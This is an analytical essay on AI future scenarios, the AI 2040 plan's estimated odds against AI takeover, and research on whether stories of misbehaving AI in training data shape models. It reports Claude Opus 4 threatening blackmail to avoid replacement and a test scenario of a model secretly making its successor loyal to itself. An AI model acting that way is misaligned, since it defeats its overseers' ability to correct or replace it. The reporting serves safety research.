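| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with harmful goals | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
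| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: physical sabotage of China's AI projects | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The 8–15% for Plan B also covers a version limited to cyberattacks and supply chains, which Hamamoto describes as allowing a shorter slowdown.

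In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the range for Plan A is 5–20%, perhaps because it includes anything similar to Plan A. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group estimated a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If so, the chance that the two countries strike the deal and still have it in good order after ten years is about 2–8% (52% of the 3–15% chance of striking it).

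An unlikely plan can still be worth recommending. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was good to recommend the plan that would be best, even to an audience that would probably not listen. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% in the race, so campaigners who moved one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the overall chance by 0.47 points. Moving one point from the race to domestic regulation would raise it by only 0.20 points. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better use of effort unless the same effort would move more than 2.35 times as much probability to domestic regulation.

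That may well be true, since a domestic law doesn't need China's agreement. The figures also come from somebody who helped write the plan. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, though he was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D.

### Forecast or recommendation?

Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*, published his remaining objections when it came out. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo called the story an "optimistic forecast" and objected that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. For example, the title gives the year in which people hand over power to AI, but it's unclear whether the group thinks this is the best date or the latest one that politics would allow. Ngo wanted a much slower handover and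 suggested leaving out the later dates.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, unintentionally gives Ngo some support in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, superintelligence arrives soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow" and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them wait. A reader who knew only the story could reasonably conclude that the group recommended starting in 2040.

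Thomas Larsen, who led the project, answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. The group also labels some details in the text itself. In the story, Americans receive an average of $45,000 each in 2032 from fees on AI and robots, while people elsewhere receive $1,200. Hamamoto notes that the group calls this gap a concession to political reality, not a fair outcome. Such labels resolve Ngo's objection where they appear, but few readers will check a supplement.

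Mowshowitz thinks that any story has to choose one path and mix hope with realism. He also thinks that if the scenario had left out dates, critics would have complained about that first. He is probably right, but the group could have given a range for each date, as it does for its forecasts.

### The politics that the plan assumes

The more damaging objection is that *AI 2040*, written partly to test Plan A, assumes that the hardest step happens. Semafor's *View* likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Friedman argues that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on.

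Alexander openly makes America wise "by narrative fiat" in the story, while its rivals have to behave believably. China agrees because it has its own fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

There is a good defence of this arrangement, but it covers only the president's choice. The group is advising the American government, and advice has to leave open what the person receiving it will do. A doctor's treatment plan assumes that the patient will take the medicine. But Friedman points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts rule on property rights, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. By the group's own standard, each of them should follow its own interests in the story.

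Friedman also doubts that any deal could satisfy both countries. China would be attracted by access to research and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as a way of holding China down. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to comply. He also notes that the group concedes in its own assessment that core work on verification is behind or has not started, although the plan needs to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years. He would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections.

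A reader of the group's announcement raised another missing possibility, that a president facing an angry public would take over the AI companies. The group describes a version of this in Plan B, where the president merges the main laboratories into one project, but in its recommended story private companies keep building AI under inspection.

In reply to the political objections, Mowshowitz argues that big changes look naive until the reasons for them become compelling. He thinks the American government's response to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of security flaws, would have sounded far-fetched a few months earlier. But the fact that surprising things happen is a weak reason to expect this particular change. Alexander makes a more modest defence, that people should use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining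 scheme, voters can ask where it would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A's.

By August the group had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Hamamoto reports that the group now thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later.

### When "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a different danger in "If and Then" (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology. He examined arguments that start from a technology nobody has built and end by calling for attention now. For example, someone might argue that if people could one day connect their brains to computers, society would face urgent questions about fairness. By the end of the sentence, the reader has forgotten the "if" and takes the questions as real. Nordmann also thought such arguments waste scarce ethical concern on problems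 that may never arise.

A scenario can lose its qualifications when people retell it, as happened with *AI 2027*. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as one of many possible futures and gave it two endings. On the *AI 2040* website, the group writes that it had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which leaves out the other possible futures. Semafor's reporter then summed up the 2025 story as "Humanity doesn't make it", which also leaves out the ending in which people survive.

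Mowshowitz expects *AI 2040* to have the same problem. He predicts that most people who discuss the plan will not read it and will reduce it to about five points, such as slowing AI down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. None of his five points includes the odds.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that people can't decide which future problems deserve attention without thinking about speculative ones, so a rule against speculation would leave important problems unexamined. Her reply is a good defence of writing about unlikely futures, but readers still need to remember that they are unlikely. For example, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised the story's 50% economic growth in a single year. That is a fair test of the group's understanding of the economy, but the growth follows only if AI becomes extremely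 capable and the two countries strike their deal, so anyone who quotes the growth figure should also quote the 3–15%.

### Five futures instead of one

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether a single actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario starts with a list of its assumptions and has two endings. CFG does not predict which scenario will happen and wants officials to test policies against all five.

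In the scenario called "Plateau", companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. In 2027 a leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards and cause a wave of cybercrime. An official who reads both endings can see that the outcome depends on whether that one training run succeeds, which is much harder to see in a story with a single path.

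Listing the assumptions also makes it easier to drop a scenario. In "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding makes "Plateau" much less likely without weakening CFG's other four scenarios.

A think tank that uses scenarios to describe most of the possible outcomes can hardly be wrong, but if it doesn't estimate how likely each one is, officials have no reason to prepare more for one than for another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, accepts that when a policy works in only some scenarios, planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely. It sees scenario planning as a way to find the right questions for forecasters.

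Planners also have to leave out nearly all possible futures, so whoever chooses the scenarios decides which ones officials will think about. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law that used five uncertain features of AI development. These could combine in 486 ways, too many to work through, so the study looked at each feature separately. Another study used 14 features, which allow more than 15 million combinations.

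*AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses six uncertainties to build five scenarios. It leaves out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. Plan A, by contrast, is part of its own story from 2029 onwards, so readers can't easily see how it would perform in a different world.

Someone could test Plan A in CFG's scenarios. In "Plateau", the deal would be very burdensome and achieve little, since it would impose inspections and a training pause on a technology that had already stalled. Mowshowitz similarly says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. The deal would be far more useful if AI were rapidly improving itself. Some parts of the plan would help in both cases. For example, outsiders could use more information about AI companies to investigate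 cybercrime as well as to prevent a takeover. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and recommended much more transparency and a large cut in the share of computing power that companies use to automate AI research. Congress could require both without waiting for China.

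## How scenarios affect the events they describe

When Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the Senate, he was trying to prevent what he had forecast. Governments, companies and voters can act on predictions about AI and change what happens, whereas a geologist's prediction doesn't affect whether a volcano erupts. Predictions may also affect AI systems, because these systems learn from text that includes stories about AI.

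In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term self-fulfilling prophecy for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. Suppose the bank owes its customers $100 million, holds $10 million in cash and has lent out the rest. It could pay everybody eventually, but it can't call in all its loans in an afternoon. If customers with 5% of the deposits panic and withdraw their money, the bank can pay them, but if customers with 15% do so, it runs out of cash and fails.

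A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people act on it. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies are both examples of performativity, the power of a description or prediction to change the thing it describes. Theories can be performative too. In the 1970s, option traders in Chicago began using prices calculated with the Black–Scholes formula, a new theory of what options should cost, and market prices moved closer to the calculated ones. After the crash of 1987, market prices moved away from them again.

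### Why a heeded warning is hard to score

If a government heeds a warning and no disaster follows, the warning looks like a failed forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster warns of an AI disaster and a reader gives each of two views a 50% chance of being right. On the first view, the danger is real, and the chance of disaster is 60% if governments ignore the warning and 10% if they act. On the second, the forecaster is an alarmist, and the chance is 2% whatever governments do.

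If governments do nothing and no disaster follows, the reader should lower the probability of the first view to about 29%. If they act and no disaster follows, it should fall only to about 48%, because that outcome was very likely under both views. So the years after a successful policy provide almost no evidence about whether it was necessary.

Comparing countries can help show whether a warning prevented a disaster or exaggerated the danger. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong even in countries that had spent much less, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. Nobody could make this comparison for a global AI catastrophe, because every country would share the outcome.

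Forecasters can also make a forecast conditional. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. If they do, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. However, forecasters need to define in advance what counts as a slowdown, or they could later count any minor regulation as one.

### What officials have done with scenarios

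The best-known official reader of *AI 2027* is J. D. Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI worried him and that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

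Vance's answer is evidence that he read the story, but not that it changed any policy. He might have worried about China even if he hadn't read it. In 2026 he was still talking about winning the AI race. The Dialog's *Magnificent humanity* quotes his view that the Trump administration had found the right balance between safety and innovation, but would have to keep working on it.

Members of Congress have also drawn on fiction and laboratory tests. On 25 June 2025 a House committee held a hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), on why the United States must lead in AI. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* includes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's account of the hearing. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried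 to blackmail an engineer.

Krishnamoorthi also used the race plot. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that he said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that this "nightmare scenario" should wake Congress up. A politician who takes seriously both a machine uprising, which is a reason to slow down, and a Chinese victory, which is a reason to speed up, may do the opposite of what either scenario's author wanted.

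Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest case of an institution that developed alongside the warnings. It began as a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The government wanted to make these models safe and to help British industry use them. The extinction statement came five weeks later, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce, but the open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March.

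The warnings more plausibly affected what the taskforce did. In June ministers chose the investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. He had just published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the government was looking very carefully at the extinction statement. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. A new government kept the institute, but in February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

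### Does talk of a race cause one?

Richard Ngo, the paid critic of *AI 2040*, objected that it takes a race between the United States and China for granted. In the abstract, both countries seem to have reasons to race, so writers assume that they will and look for ways to make the race safer. Ngo thinks this makes racing look like the default and restraint look naive, which helps bring the race about.

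Ngo expects AI to disrupt politics inside the United States and China well before anyone builds superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious. Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of men like Elon Musk, and China's rulers care greatly about stability. He also points out that the United States could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union if domestic conflicts, such as the one over civil rights, had not taken up so much of its attention.

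Ngo compares the mistake in *AI 2040* to John von Neumann's. Von Neumann reasoned from game theory that war with the Soviet Union was coming and favoured striking first, yet the two superpowers never fought a nuclear war. The evidence for von Neumann's view is mostly second-hand, from his family's recollections and a remark that *Life* magazine printed after his death. The comparison is a little unfair, since *AI 2040* recommends a treaty with the rival, not an attack.

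Whether talk of a race can cause one depends on what each side would gain by racing alone. This table gives invented values for the four possible outcomes, from one government's point of view.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 8 | 4 |

If the government thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will race, holding back is worth 7.5 on average and racing is worth 7, so it holds back. If alarming stories raise its estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so it races. If the rival assigns the same values to the outcomes and reads the same stories, both governments race, though each would have preferred that neither did.

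But if racing alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and stories would make no difference. *AI 2040* says that an unchecked race endangers both countries, which puts it closer to the first case. The inspections in its plan would reduce mistrust, but Ngo could reply that a story in which neither side trusts the other also teaches readers to expect mistrust.

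Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms but rejected the claim that the group had uncritically assumed a very rapid rise in AI's abilities. He said that companies' use of AI to speed up AI research was already having a large effect on the real world. METR's report on Anthropic, four months later, supported him on that point, but it doesn't settle whether governments will race.

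The AI rivalry between the United States and China also began before the scenarios of 2025, though stories like *AI 2027* could have strengthened it. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. At the 2025 hearing, one witness, Beall (2025), said he was grateful for the countless headlines about a race with China because they had at least partly woken people up to an "existential challenge".

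Some writers hope that their descriptions will come true because people believe them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which no country would try to dominate AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper says that for this deterrence to work, "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* calls the paper explicitly self-fulfilling.

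### Training AI on stories about bad AI

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. If that text describes many AI systems that lie and seize power, the model might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). If he is right, people who write scenarios to warn about AI could make the outcomes they describe more likely.

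Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

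The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one scenario, based on *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but none matched the second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

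| Training text | Questions matched by the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI had a far larger effect than stories of bad AI. The extra bad stories raised the rate of harmful answers only from 45% to 51% on the first set and not at all on the second. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so both rates may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than an inclination to do harm.

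Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad stories also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because examples of bad behaviour make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training. The models were far weaker than commercial ones, and the questions tested their stated choices rather than their actions with real tools.

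OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a much stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* in March 2026. It gave one copy 230,000 of the good documents, another the same number of bad ones and a third none. It then trained all three on mathematics and coding problems, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller.

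The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones usually behaved about equally well, and on every test both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that documents about AI misbehaviour may help simply by making the subject more prominent to the model. A member of Tice's team replied that they had made the documents in about three days and that better ones might do more.

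Anthropic put more of the blame on stories. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's secrets to avoid being replaced, and in one version of the test it did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic wrote on X in May 2026 that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

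The technical report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It concluded that the main problem was a gap in post-training. Anthropic had trained the model's behaviour mostly in conversations, not in tasks where it could use tools. In these unfamiliar tasks, the model seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

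Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI behaving admirably. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay, objects that this does not show that stories of evil AI caused the blackmail. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about dangerous AI helps to create it.) The model might have been imitating human blackmailers or following the cues of a contrived plot, and the stories of admirable AI could have counteracted either tendency.

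A better test would be to train two large models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories of evil AI, then give both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues did something similar, but with models too weak to act as agents. The critical essay argues that even if the stories did cause the blackmail, the fault would lie with the company that chose the training text, not with novelists or safety researchers.

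The AI Futures Project had already answered this charge against its own story in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, that developers could filter out harmful text or add good stories, and that one more scenario adds very little to the training data. The last point is the strongest. The documents added in Tice and colleagues' experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, and it would take 110,000 long scenarios of 50,000 tokens each to match that.

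The first point has held up less well. The group cited Claude 4 as a model that behaved as its developers had trained it to, but Anthropic later concluded that the model fell back on pretraining where post-training had left a gap. Anthropic closed the gap with more training and says none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

### What gradual scenarios leave out

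Jedlička's critique of gradual disempowerment draws on the sociology that began with ideas like Merton's. Jedlička objects to more than the lack of any restraining feedback in these scenarios. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition. He thinks this makes their scenarios technologically deterministic, even though they discuss economics and politics. In his view they leave out these mechanisms:

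| Mechanism | How it could redirect AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe AI is doing, accurate or not | Workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | People who lose from AI organise against it, and those who depend on it defend it | The Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12 |
| Path dependence and lock-in | Early choices become hard to reverse | An 1846 law that settled the width of Britain's railway tracks |
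| Differences between countries | AI spreads at different speeds under different institutions | Strict rules in the EU, state control in China, looser rules in the United States |
| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI, while others rebel when it limits their freedom | Children who bonded within days with robots that could not speak |

Jedlička imagines these mechanisms combining to produce a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence to it.

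His main new idea is the social singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI itself, such as an intelligence explosion. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold, and that is powerful enough to change how AI develops. It could happen even if nobody ever built a superintelligent machine, just as a bank run can ruin a sound bank. The upheaval might stop the technology, which would make predictions of the singularity self-defeating. It might also fail to stop it, and the technological singularity could still follow.

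Jedlička doesn't claim to know when such an upheaval would come. One reason for caution is an example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot without encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and everybody joins in. If the person who needed one rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though an observer would find the two crowds almost identical.

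History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but is less clear about whether they succeed. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but the machines stayed in use. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, since farmers in parts of southern England were slow to bring the machines back. Kulveit and colleagues also mention revolt, but expect states with AI-run security forces to suppress it, which is a reason to think resistance might fail in future even where it once worked.

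### Alarm in 2026

AI caused plenty of alarm in 2026. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz report in *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* that the Pope used his first encyclical to call for major regulation of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on the company's website that it was a time for extreme caution and that OpenAI would unilaterally stop scaling up its models if necessary. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data.

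Much of this alarm is about things AI already does or may soon do, not about a singularity. The Pope's concerns included war and lost livelihoods. At a House roundtable, members of both parties raised worries including fake pornography, energy use and military AI that might refuse to fire, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

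That is evidence for Jedlička's broader claim that people will push back, but against the idea that they will do so because they expect a singularity. A backlash over jobs would be an ordinary political conflict, like those that followed earlier machines. Concerns about jobs and a singularity could still reinforce each other, since Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction did not make people care less about immediate harms.

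The alarm had also not visibly slowed the technology by the autumn, judging by METR's findings at Anthropic. Expectations about AI may so far have done more to speed it up than the alarm has done to slow it down. Jedlička's definition of a social singularity includes a society that treats the singularity as inevitable and acts accordingly. This fairly describes OpenAI's investors, so if a social singularity has begun, it may be in the financial markets.

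Public reaction may make catastrophe less likely or only harder to predict, depending on how likely it is to backfire. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if society stayed passive. Suppose also that a backlash has a 40% chance of restraining AI and cutting the risk to 5%, a 30% chance of changing nothing, and a 30% chance of leading to repression or a more desperate race and raising the risk to 40%. The average risk is still 20%. If the chance that the backlash makes things worse were only 10%, and the chance that it changes nothing 50%, the average would fall to 16%.

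These figures are invented for illustration. The mechanisms Jedlička describes make any smooth path to disempowerment less likely, because they give events many more ways to change course. To show that catastrophe is also less likely, he would need evidence that public reaction restrains dangerous technology more often than it makes the danger worse. He does not claim this, and he warns that societies may have escaped past technological traps by luck.

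One of his own mechanisms also makes the scenario he criticises more plausible. If the European Union restrains AI while the United States and China do not, European firms will face the kind of competition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to wear resistance down. Resistance would then have to succeed in several countries at about the same time, or governments would have to shield their economies from countries that had not restrained AI.
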